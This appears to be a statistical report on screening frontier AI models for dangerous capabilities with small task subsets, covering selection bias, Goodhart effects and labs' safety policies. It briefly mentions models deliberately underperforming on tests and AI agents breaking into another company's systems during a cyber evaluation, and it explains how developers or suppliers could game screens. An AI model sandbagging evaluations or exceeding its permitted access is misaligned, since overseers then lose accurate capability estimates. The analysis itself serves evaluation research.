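| 45% | 90% | 80% | 47 | 153 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 96% | 64% | 79 | 121 | 0.4 |
| 35% | 99% | 44% | 116 | 84 | 0.1 |

As the passing score is lowered, preventing each additional miss takes more full runs. Lowering it from 50% to 45% takes about 19 extra full runs for every missed model it prevents. Going from 45% to 40% takes about 52, and from 40% to 35% about 150.

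Even 150 runs may be worth paying for. They would cost $1.2 million at about $8,000 per run, the earlier estimate for a suite of 80 cyber tasks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Preventing a miss is worth $1.2 million if the missed model has even a one-in-80,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage. But running the automated tests on all 200 models would cost only $1.6 million, so there would be little reason to screen them. Screening is much easier to justify if each full run also takes weeks of expert red-teaming, because there may not be enough experts for 116 runs, let alone 200.

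Sensitivity also counts all misses equally. Most missed models will probably be just above the threshold, since models far above it usually do well on the subset too. But a screen can also make the much worse mistake of missing a specialist that is far above the threshold and weak at the subset's tasks.

### Why sensitivity is hard to measure

An evaluator can measure the screen's specificity on models known to be below the threshold, which are plentiful. If the screen clears 152 of 190 such models, its estimated specificity is 80%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Measuring sensitivity requires models known to be above the threshold. If the screen flags 9 out of 10 of these, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 99.7%.

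A perfect record means little when it is short. If a screen has caught all n of the dangerous models it was tried on, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that its sensitivity is at least

0.05^(1/n)

If a screen flags every dangerous model it is tested on, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its sensitivity is 5% for one model, 37% for three and 74% for ten. An evaluator would need 29 dangerous models without a miss to show a sensitivity of at least 90%, and 59 to show 95%. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its highest level of cyber capability, in September 2026, so a screen that flagged it would have shown a sensitivity of at least 5%.

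It can also be unclear which models are above a threshold. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated some models as above a threshold only because it couldn't rule this out. If a screen clears such a model, nobody can tell whether it missed a dangerous model or correctly cleared a harmless one. Successive models from one developer also have much in common, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten unrelated models.

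Misses are also hard to discover, because a model that passes the subset never gets the full score that could reveal the mistake. The same is true of an underrated solution in a coevolved search.

The evaluator can partly make up for the shortage of dangerous models by measuring the subset's prediction error on all her reference models, including those below the threshold. She can then choose a margin based on that error, as in the example of the model at 52%. This uses far more data, but it assumes that the subset predicts dangerous models' scores as accurately as harmless models' scores, which is doubtful for models stronger than any before them.

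### OpenAI's Scalable Evaluations and Deep Dives

The OpenAI framework of April 2025 comes close to a screen. Every model it covers goes through automated tests, called Scalable Evaluations, before release. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for these tests in advance, which are scores suggesting that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend no further action.

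A model with a High capability, which significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, needs safeguards before release. A model with a Critical capability, which creates a new kind of threat, needs them even during development.

If the group wants more evidence, it can recommend a Deep Dive, which may involve expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or tests by outside organisations. OpenAI adopted automated tests partly because it was releasing models more often, and it planned periodic Deep Dives to check that those tests were working. It aims for tests with high precision and high recall, but its policy gives no figure for either. Precision is the share of flagged models that are above the threshold, and recall is another name for sensitivity.

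Some models don't reach the automated stage. OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates and distilled models (usually smaller models trained on the output of larger ones) only if their capabilities have risen unexpectedly and significantly. If OpenAI distils or fine-tunes a model from one that was below the High threshold, the new model ordinarily needs no extra safety measures. OpenAI is relying on the new model's resemblance to an earlier one, without a new test score, so somebody has to notice if capabilities have risen.

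The group also bases its decision on all the available evidence, including how sound the tests are, and not on the scores alone. OpenAI adds in its newer document that some tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but reaching the chosen score does not prove that it has.

### METR's template

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for developers whose models are well behind the best. A developer can treat a model as safe with respect to catastrophic risk if it scores below the cut-off on every listed general benchmark and every listed cheap test related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and if it has had no special training on chemical or biological data. If the model fails any of these conditions, the developer runs more intensive evaluations and takes safety and security measures based on the results.

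METR leaves the cut-offs blank but gives reference scores. On a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, for instance, human experts score 79% and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scores 57.4%. The template sets the cut-offs significantly below these reference scores because simple benchmarks are "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities".

Requiring a model to stay below every cut-off raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. If five tests each flag 60% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, at least one test will flag 99% of the dangerous models but also 41% of the harmless ones. Real tests overlap a good deal, so the gain in sensitivity would be smaller. The rule about biological data helps to catch specialised models that general tests would miss.

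In the template's later stage, the developer takes a different shortcut by finding tasks that seem to be prerequisites for the dangerous capability and showing that the model can't do them, even with serious elicitation. If a model can't find a simple software flaw, it presumably can't carry out an attack that depends on finding one. Failure on such tasks can rule out a capability without predicting the model's score on the full suite.

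An evolutionary search would have trouble finding prerequisites because it looks for tasks that match past averages. Experts in a kind of attack would have to judge which skills it requires, and they could be wrong too. Model E failed an easy task and still solved harder ones, so an easier task isn't necessarily a prerequisite.

### Anthropic's two assessments and their replacement

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company first carried out a preliminary assessment to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

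- The model's results on automated tests in risk-relevant domains had improved by as much as one would expect from multiplying the computing power used in training by four.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation had accumulated.

The official in charge of the policy could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. Otherwise, the model needed no further testing.

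This screen compared each model with the last fully tested model instead of with the danger threshold, which helped it catch gradual progress. If each new model improved by the equivalent of 1.5 times the computing power, the fourth would be about five times ahead of the last fully tested model and would trigger a new assessment. But a single model could be almost four times ahead and still skip the full assessment, which was safe only if the earlier model had been well below the danger threshold. The policy therefore let the official set a smaller step when a model was only just below the threshold.

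In the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to map the likely threats, show that the model lacked the necessary skills even with realistic elicitation, and forecast how the model's results might improve before the next round. If the company couldn't show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it, then strengthen its safeguards and test for the next threshold up.

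Anthropic dropped this scheme in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on December 2. Under this version, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public.

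The new policy keeps a trigger based on comparison with earlier models but has no fourfold rule, so the decision depends more on judgement. Anthropic says in the policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The danger is that the company deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also bears the consequences of finding that it has. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the new reports still rely largely on the company's own account. They also report that Anthropic made the change partly because the old policy's burdensome consequences gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold.

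### Adding an evolved subset

In all these schemes, experts choose the tests for their connection to a threat. OpenAI's biology tests, for example, cover five stages of making a weapon, from idea to release. A coevolved subset would contain whichever tasks best predicted past scores, and might leave out a whole stage if results on the other four predicted the total well enough. The evaluator could require some tasks from every stage, but this would make the predictions somewhat less accurate.

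An evolved subset could also save less effort than it appears to. The Scalable Evaluations already run automatically, and the Deep Dives take most of the effort. Using a subset of the Scalable Evaluations would add a screening stage before them, and a dangerous model could be missed at either stage. If each stage has a sensitivity of 90% and their errors are independent, together they catch only 81% of dangerous models. To reduce the number of Deep Dives safely, the subset would have to predict their results, and few models have been through them.

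### Astra and thresholds already crossed

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, its then-unreleased model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached this conclusion the night before the announcement, based on preliminary tests over the previous few days and expert judgement.

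OpenAI acted before the remaining tests were complete. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Many Astra training and evaluation jobs were still on hold. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, partly because its AI agents had earlier broken into another company's systems during a cyber evaluation.

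In the 200-model example, a false alarm led to one extra run of the full suite. If a company tightens security as soon as it can't rule out a threshold, a false alarm may also delay a flagship model by weeks. Acting early is sensible when the danger is great, but it gives developers more reason to set a high passing score or to prefer models that score low.

By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Any subset of ExploitBench would have predicted that score perfectly, but neither a subset nor the full benchmark could show how much further Astra's abilities went. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built the new test with 20 recent flaws. In expert-led assessments, the model broke out of a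 well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI later released the model as GPT-6 Astra, and its system card confirms the Critical rating.

Once a company presumes that its best models are above a threshold, it no longer needs to screen them for it. It could still screen for the next threshold, as Anthropic's old policy required. OpenAI can't do this for Astra's cyber skills, because Critical is the highest level in its framework, but it could for biology and AI self-improvement, which also have Critical thresholds.

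A subset could also help screen smaller models derived from a dangerous one. OpenAI's usual exemption applies only to models derived from a model below the High threshold, so a distilled version of Astra would not qualify. A developer might use a subset to argue that such a version is too weak to need Astra's safeguards. Missing a dangerous model would be as serious here as in any other screen, and the subset would need distilled reference models.

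The safeguards themselves are harder to test with a subset. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass them, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A subset might predict the average refusal rate well, but an attacker needs only one method that works, and the subset might not include it.

Using the subset only to decide which models get the full suite first would be safer. When few secure computers are available, the evaluator could start with the models with the highest subset scores and still test all the others later. A misleading score would then delay a full evaluation instead of cancelling it, and the delay does little harm as long as the developer doesn't release the model in the meantime.

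The subset could also provide an early warning between scheduled evaluations. A developer could run it every week on models still in training and order a full evaluation whenever the score rose sharply. If the scheduled evaluations went ahead regardless, the subset could only add full runs, so a model it missed would still be tested as much as it is today. However, staff who saw the weekly scores might start using them to choose between versions of a model.

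Demand for such quick checks may grow. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI was working on a framework for this and had promised in August to revise its Preparedness Framework. No revised version appears to have come out by early December, so the two-stage scheme of April 2025 still applies. If OpenAI requires new evidence before each training run, it will have to decide which tests to run much more often, and often on models that are still changing.

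## Why choosing models by a predicted score makes the prediction wrong

A developer who picks the version with the lowest subset score tends to pick one that the subset underrates, as in the earlier example of three equally capable versions. In practice the versions also differ in ability, so the one that comes last usually does so partly because it is less capable and partly because the subset happens to over-represent tasks it fails.

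*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. A manager who picks the option with the highest estimated value gets, on average, less than the estimate. In safety testing, a model picked for its low predicted danger is, on average, more dangerous than predicted.

### How far the lowest score misleads

Let T be a model's full score, P its subset score and e the error of the prediction, so that

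P = T + e

Assume that T and e follow bell curves and are independent of each other, that the errors average zero, and that one candidate's error is unrelated to another's. If T has a standard deviation of σT and e one of σe, the subset scores have a standard deviation of

σP = √(σT² + σe²)

In a hypothetical pool of models, the full scores average 50%, σT is 4 points and σe is 3 points, so σP is 5 points. Error accounts for 9/25, or 36%, of the variance in subset scores. If a model scores 10 points below average on the subset, the best guess is that 3.6 of those points are error and 6.4 are a real difference.

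The lowest of N subset scores lies on average c × σP below the mean, where c is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives the average distance between the highest and lowest draws as 3.078 standard deviations for 10 draws and 5.015 for 100. The curve is symmetrical, so the lowest draw is on average as far below the mean as the highest is above it, and c is half this distance, or 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100.

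Since a share σe²/σP² of the gap is error, the lowest subset score understates that model's full score on average by

c × σP × σe²/σP² = c × σe²/σP

With 100 candidates, the lowest subset score averages 50 − 2.51 × 5 = 37.5%. It understates that model's full score by an average of 2.51 × 9/5 = 4.5 points, so the full score averages 42.0%. If the capability threshold is 40%, the chosen model appears safe on the subset, but its average full score is above the threshold. In about two out of three such searches, the developer chooses a missed model.

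| Candidates | σe | Lowest subset score, on average | Full score of that model, on average | Understatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 points | 42.3% | 45.1% | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 3 points | 37.5% | 42.0% | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 1 point | 43.7% | 44.0% | 0.4 points |
| 100 | 1 point | 39.7% | 40.3% | 0.6 points |

With only ten candidates, the lowest score is usually still above 40%, so the screen flags the model. A more accurate subset helps more than a shorter list of candidates. Cutting σe to a third reduces the understatement for 100 candidates more than sevenfold, because the formula squares the error. The developer also chooses a model that really is less capable, with an average full score of 40.3% instead of 42.0%.

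A developer who wants a less dangerous model is right to choose the one with the lowest predicted score. Even the inaccurate subset finds a model 8 points below the pool's average. The only mistake is treating the predicted 37.5% as the model's score on the full evaluation. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, likewise attributes the problem to overly optimistic estimates of what decisions will yield, rather than to the decisions themselves.

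A model that scored 37.5% would be underrated by just as much, on average, even if nobody had selected it. But fewer than one model in 150 scores that low in this pool, and overrated models at the other end balance the underrated ones, so an evaluator who checks the subset's average error on the whole pool will find nothing wrong. An evaluator who picks the lowest scorer, however, will usually get a model with a score this low.

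Requiring a passing score has a similar effect, even if the developer never compares candidates. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, points out that decision-makers overvalue options they accept because an estimate clears a fixed bar. In the invented pool, the models that score below 40% on the subset average 38.1% on it and 42.4% on the full suite. This gap arises partly because only about six in a thousand models in the pool are really below 40%.

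### Errors that related models share

The candidates in a real search are often versions of one model, so their errors are not independent. If a subset leaves out the kind of task that a model is best at, the predicted score is too low for every version of that model. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the formula above for the highest of several scores and divide the error into a part that all candidates share and a part specific to each. The shared part raises or lowers every score, including the winner's, by the same amount. It can't affect which candidate wins, so only the individual part goes into the formula.

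Suppose half of the error variance in the example is shared. With 100 candidates, the understatement due to selection falls from 4.5 points to 2.5. But the shared error has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and the evaluator has only one subset. A shared error of one standard deviation in the wrong direction would bring the total to 4.6 points, leaving her no better off. Half is a plausible share, because in Hu and Tang's experiments, where language models rewrote their own instructions, the individual part made up 44–60% of the noise variance in a rewrite's measured gain.

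Versions of one model also tend to have similar full scores, which makes selection more misleading. If σT is only 1 point and the individual error is as in the last example, error accounts for 82% of the variance in subset scores between versions. The lowest of 100 versions then scores 5.9 points below average on the subset, but its full score is only 1.1 points below average. The developer would see what looks like a substantial safety improvement, but about 4.8 points of that difference would be luck.

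Researchers disagree about how much unrelated models share their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear family effect among 15 small models that estimated rough quantities. Different models erred on the same questions in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.37 to 0.60 depending on the data set. Both papers study answers to single questions, so they are only indirect evidence about the error of a subset score. An evaluator can detect and subtract a shared error only if her reference models share it, so if errors are specific to model families, she needs reference models from the same family as the candidates.

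The bell-curve assumption can also fail. Suppose one model in a hundred is a specialist that the subset underrates by 20 points, and the rest of the pool is unchanged. A search through 100 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one specialist, and a specialist will usually have the lowest predicted score. Its full score is about 50%, no lower than a randomly picked model's.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows mathematically that selecting on a flawed measure still improves the true goal when the measure's errors follow a bell curve. When extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so stronger selection makes the true goal worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the opposite case, where the goal has the more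 extreme values and optimization stays useful. Fifteen reference models are too few to show which case applies, because an error that affects one model in a hundred will probably not appear among them.

### Goodhart's law in four forms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the relationship between a measure and the goal it stands for can collapse. All four can affect a task subset, and they often occur together.

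*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect derived above. Anyone who selects on an inexact measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal, and no choice of measure avoids this entirely. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that Goodhart's original law doesn't seem to be about this effect, and that a definition broad enough to include it is very broad. Regressional Goodhart is the easiest form to deal with. An evaluator who knows the pool's average and the two standard deviations can estimate a full score of about 42% from a subset score of 37.5%, without knowing how many candidates the developer tried.

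*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection leads to scores so extreme that the old relationship no longer holds. Sometimes the relationship was always too simple. Suppose the reference models scored between 30% and 60%, and the subset consists of medium-difficulty tasks because those distinguished the models best. A version that fails every medium task scores 0 on the subset, whether it solves all the easy tasks in the suite or none of them. In other cases the relationship itself changes at the extreme. Among past models, the lowest scorers may have been weak at everything. A search through hundreds of versions may find one that does badly only on long inputs, which most of the subset's tasks happen to have, and does well on the rest of the suite. Model E in the six-task example had a similar profile. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart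 to extrapolation, and notes that the extremal form is harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

*Causal* Goodhart requires someone to change the model instead of just choosing it. Suppose many tasks in the subset involve one database program, and past models that were good at programming did well on both those tasks and the others. A developer removes documents about that program from the training data, hoping to make the model less dangerous. The subset score drops sharply, but the full score hardly changes because the model still has the general programming skill that produced both scores. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher whose students take two tests with correlated results. If she trains general test-taking skills, she removes one reason the same students did well on both, and one result becomes a poorer guide to the other. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling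 Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give another example, from training a language model to raise an automated score of answer quality. Informative answers tend to be longer, so the score may come to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone with a different aim who knows which measure will be used. For example, a supplier could sell customised models to a company that screens each one with a subset. If the supplier makes 50 versions and submits only the one with the lowest danger score, the company sees a single model and treats its score as an ordinary one, even though the supplier chose the model for that score. A model may also deliberately underperform on a test, which makes its score misleading even if everyone at the developer is honest.

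The supplier's trick works through ordinary regressional error, so the company could correct for it if it had the right figures for the pool. The other forms can't be corrected this way, because the evaluator would have to know what happens at scores she has never observed, or how a change in training affected the tasks she didn't run.

### Choosing, tuning and training

Choosing among finished models is the mildest kind of selection, because the developer can at worst pick the model with the largest error. The effect also grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 100 to 1,000 candidates raises c from 2.51 to 3.24, which adds 1.3 points to the understatement in the main example.

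Tuning is a stronger form of selection than choosing among finished models, because each result influences what the developer tries next. A team might adjust the mix of training data or the amount of safety training, run the subset, and keep the change if the danger score fell. Small lucky results on the same few tasks can then add up. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives theoretical limits on the error with and without this feedback. If someone tests k models on n tasks without having used those tasks to choose the models, the largest error is on the order of √(log k/n). If each model may depend on earlier results, it can be as large as √(k/n). For 100 models and 500 tasks, these formulas give about 10 and 45 percentage points.

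Those figures leave out constants, and the error in practice has been smaller than the second formula suggests. Researchers have reused popular benchmarks for years without ruining them, and the paper attributes part of this to the similarity of the models. Models that make nearly the same mistakes give a search fewer different errors to exploit. Hu and Tang suggest that an effect they call lock-in could also slow the build-up of error. If a team reuses the same tasks, the version it has kept probably owes part of its good score to luck, and a new version has to beat that score. But lock-in could also make the team hold on to a version that was merely lucky.

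After tuning, a good score shows which version scored best on the tasks used to guide the tuning. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from how well the tuning procedure's output would do on new tasks, which is more useful to know. For a safety evaluator, the new tasks are the rest of the full suite, which she used the small subset to avoid running.

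Training on the subset, or on tasks that resemble it, is potentially the strongest kind of selection, since it can create new errors. Suppose a model solves half of a 200-task suite, including 10 of the 20 tasks in the subset. If a developer trains it to refuse those 20 tasks and nothing else changes, the subset score falls from 50% to 0, but the full score falls only to 45%, since the model still solves 90 of the other 180 tasks. If the training also removes the underlying skill, both scores fall and the subset remains a fair guide to the full score. The size of the error depends on how narrowly the training changed the model's behavior, and no general formula gives it in advance.

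This order is rough, because a single cautious adjustment does less damage than a choice among ten thousand finished models. A team can also move from one kind to another without noticing, for instance by first using the subset to compare finished versions and then adjusting the next training run to improve the result.

Keeping the tasks secret protects much better against training on them than against choosing models by their scores. A developer who doesn't have the tasks can't train on them directly. But *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the bias from ranking models comes from sampling noise, so it persists on private benchmarks. If an outside tester keeps the subset secret but reports every version's score, the developer can still pick the version that the subset underrates most.

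### Shipping the most capable model that passes

Selection can also cause errors in the safe direction. If a company wants a model for finding software flaws and picks the version with the highest cyber score, the subset probably overstates that version's abilities, and the worst result is a false alarm. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) analyses a similar case in ordinary development, where a team picks the model with the highest score and then tests whether an update improves on it. Luck has inflated the chosen model's score, which makes it harder to beat, so the team is less likely to adopt a useless update.

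Selection is a problem even for developers who aren't looking for a low danger score. A developer usually wants the most capable model it is allowed to release, so it screens its candidates, sets aside those that fail, and ships the best of the rest. This favours models whose dangerous capabilities the subset misses, because general and dangerous capabilities tend to rise together. The most capable models that pass are therefore the most likely to have a high full score and a subset score that is too low.

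Suppose the pool is safer than before, with full scores that average 34%, while σT is still 4 points and σe is still 3. The threshold and the passing score are both 40%. Among 100 candidates, about 7 are above the threshold on average, and the screen catches about 5 of them and misses 2. A developer who picked at random from the models that passed would have only a 2% chance of getting a missed model.

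Suppose the developer ships the most capable model that passed, and general capability ranks the models in exactly the same order as the full danger score. The developer will then ship a missed model whenever the pool contains one, which happens in 87% of searches with 100 candidates and 19% of searches with ten. A perfect match between general and dangerous capability is unrealistic, but with a correlation of 0.7, the chance of shipping a missed model from 100 candidates is still about one in four, more than ten times the chance with a random pick.

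The screen's sensitivity is the same in all these cases, but which passing model reaches the public changes. An evaluator who looks only at the share of dangerous models caught won't see that difference. In the earlier 200-model example, the screen missed one dangerous model in ten, and whether that is acceptable may depend on whether the developer releases the model it missed.

In the safer pool, adding a margin by lowering the passing score from 40% to 35% reduces the chance of shipping a missed model from 87% to about 12%, even if the two capabilities match perfectly. But the screen then sends 42 of the 100 models to the full suite instead of 12. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes such margins as current practice. Developers choose a pass condition that indicates a model is still some distance from the threshold, and measure that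 distance in months or in "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. A margin in months was presumably not designed with selection in mind. To find out whether it is wide enough, an evaluator would have to convert it into points on the suite and account for how many versions the developer chose from.

Another option is to change the rule for passing. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) studies how to get the best outcome within a budget, such as when scheduling maintenance with limited crew hours. In its tests, a rule based on a single estimate of each plan's resource use overran the budget. A rule that limited the probability of an overrun kept to the budget but gave up some of the benefit. The equivalent for a screen would be to pass a model only if its full score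 has, say, less than a 1% chance of being above the threshold. When choosing among many candidates, that probability has to come from the whole distribution of errors, including the rare large ones, and a small set of reference models provides little information about those.

### When selection does little harm

The understatement is less of a concern for a developer that has an accurate subset and compares only a few versions. In the main example, it was 0.4 points with ten candidates and a σe of 1 point, which matters only for a model right at the threshold. With three candidates and the less accurate subset, it would be 1.5 points.

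The size of the overestimate also depends on how far apart the candidates' true values are. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives results for a choice among three options whose estimates have a standard error of 1. If the options are equally good, the chosen option's true value falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. The shortfall is 0.54 if the true values are 1 apart and 0.07 if they are 3 apart, in which case the best option is chosen 98% of the time. The original 2006 paper gave the middle figure as 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation, which made the effect appear to fade much faster than it does.

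For a pool with a σT of 4 points, σe must be no more than about 1.7 points with 10 candidates, or 1.3 with 100, to keep the understatement below 1 point. EssenceBench's 100-question subsets had errors of 1.4 to 1.8 points on ordinary benchmarks, which is close to the limit for 10 candidates, as long as the new models resemble the old ones. Short tests of agent tasks have much larger errors, and even the better results typically have a σe of 5 points. With that error in the same pool, the lowest predicted score among 10 candidates is on average 6 points below that model's full score.

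Adding tasks makes the subset more accurate, but how much this helps depends on how much the candidates differ in capability. If they differ widely, doubling the number of tasks roughly halves the understatement. If they are equally capable, as versions of one model nearly are, Xu and colleagues' analysis implies that halving it takes four times as many tasks. A developer who compares a few closely related models may therefore have a bigger problem than one who compares many very different models.

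The number of candidates is also easy to undercount, because it includes every version whose score could have influenced the choice, not just the finalists. If three teams each pick the best of their own 20 versions and the company then compares the three winners, it has chosen from 60 versions. An evaluator who receives only the final model needs a record of those earlier comparisons before she can accept that there were few candidates.

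## What happened when systems were selected or trained on a proxy score

No published experiment has tested the effect of selecting or training systems on a proxy score for a dangerous-capability suite. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers, chatbots and coding agents, which researchers usually selected for high scores. Scores lost little reliability when researchers used a large test to choose among finished systems. They became much less reliable when researchers tuned agents on a few tasks or optimized answers against a learned score.

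### Choosing on the same test for years

For years, machine-learning researchers compared image classifiers on the same public test images. If they had been picking classifiers partly because they happened to do well on those images, accuracy should drop on new ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures, as similar to the original as they could make it. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), they reported that a broad range of classifiers lost 4 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on the new set.

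Selection probably explains little of that drop. Newer classifiers lost less than older ones, even though their designers had had more time to adapt to the old images. The old test has 10,000 images, so the standard error at 90% accuracy is 0.3 points, and picking the best of 1,000 equally good classifiers would inflate the score by only about 1 point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the classifiers were sensitive to tiny differences between the old and new images.

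*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extends the experiment to a much larger set of images. Accuracy dropped again, but the classifiers stayed in almost exactly the same order. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new test.

This is good evidence that people can reuse a large test for years and still rank systems correctly. It is less reassuring for dangerous-capability evaluations. For a model that solves half of the suite, a random 50-task subset has a standard error of about 7 points, more than 20 times that of the CIFAR-10 test. A drop of 4 to 10 points in every score would also change some threshold decisions, even if the ranking stayed the same.

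Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, splits each test set in two. Participants see their scores on the public part during the competition, and the private part decides the final ranking. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Higgs boson competition with nearly 2,000 participants in which the leader on the public part finished eighth on the private part. That team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, so it was tuning with feedback rather than choosing among finished systems. The public score had a sharp peak that did not appear on the private data.

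*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows other competitions with large gaps between the two scores, but it chose some of them for having the largest gaps, so they are weak evidence about the typical competition. *The Ladder* (2015) points out that the split makes the final ranking more reliable but does not keep the public scores accurate. An evaluator who kept using a subset after developers had tuned on it would have the same problem.

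Luck affects scores more on small tests. By 2024, the organisers of ARC Prize, a reasoning contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). The organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting, although participants never saw the tasks. If 10,000 entries could each solve half of all such tasks and their errors were independent, luck alone would put the highest score about 19 points above 50%. Real entries resemble each other, so the actual effect was probably much smaller.

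### Publishing the best of several variants

Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users to vote between two answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a March 2025 test in which the site received two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B and was not told that they were identical. The paper found that a developer could gain an advantage even from identical copies by publishing only the better score. On average, the better of two such scores is too high by 0.56 standard errors.

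The experimenters also submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, and nine other models ranked between them. Developers who compare such variants can therefore rise many places on the leaderboard, but part of the gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

Arena scores come from a limited sample of votes, as subset scores do from a limited sample of tasks. Because the experiment used identical copies, any difference between their scores had to be error, so the lack of a separate full measure didn't matter. A developer could exploit this kind of error on a dangerous-capability test by submitting one model several times and reporting the lowest score. An evaluator can prevent this by keeping every result.

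### Coding agents evolved on a few tasks

The evolution of coding agents is a closer parallel. The language model stays the same, and the search changes the harness, including its instructions, tools and the code that connects them. Running every version on a full benchmark would be expensive, so researchers test most versions on a few tasks.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that rewrites its own code and ran it for 80 rounds, each producing one new version. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, each version first attempted 10 tasks. Versions that could still edit code attempted 50 more, from a set designed to represent the full benchmark. A version that solved over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranked among the top two then attempted another 140. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, versions that solved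 over 40% of the first 10 tasks then attempted a random set of 50.

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) evolved an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks and tested it on all 225. In *DarwinX*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks for searching and testing in one experiment but separate tasks in others. They evolved one harness on 94 command-line tasks from the TerminalWorld benchmark and tested it on 41 others. They evolved another on 300 invented browser tasks marked by a language model and tested it on 1,260 tasks from an existing benchmark with programmed checks.

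| Search | Score on the search tasks | Score on the wider or separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 14.0% to 38.0% | 14.2% to 30.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 50.8% to 93.2% | 93.3% at the end |
| DarwinX, TerminalWorld | 50.5% to 100% | 61.0% to 68.3% |
| DarwinX, browser tasks | 19.7% to 38.4% partway through | 43.5% to 93.0% |

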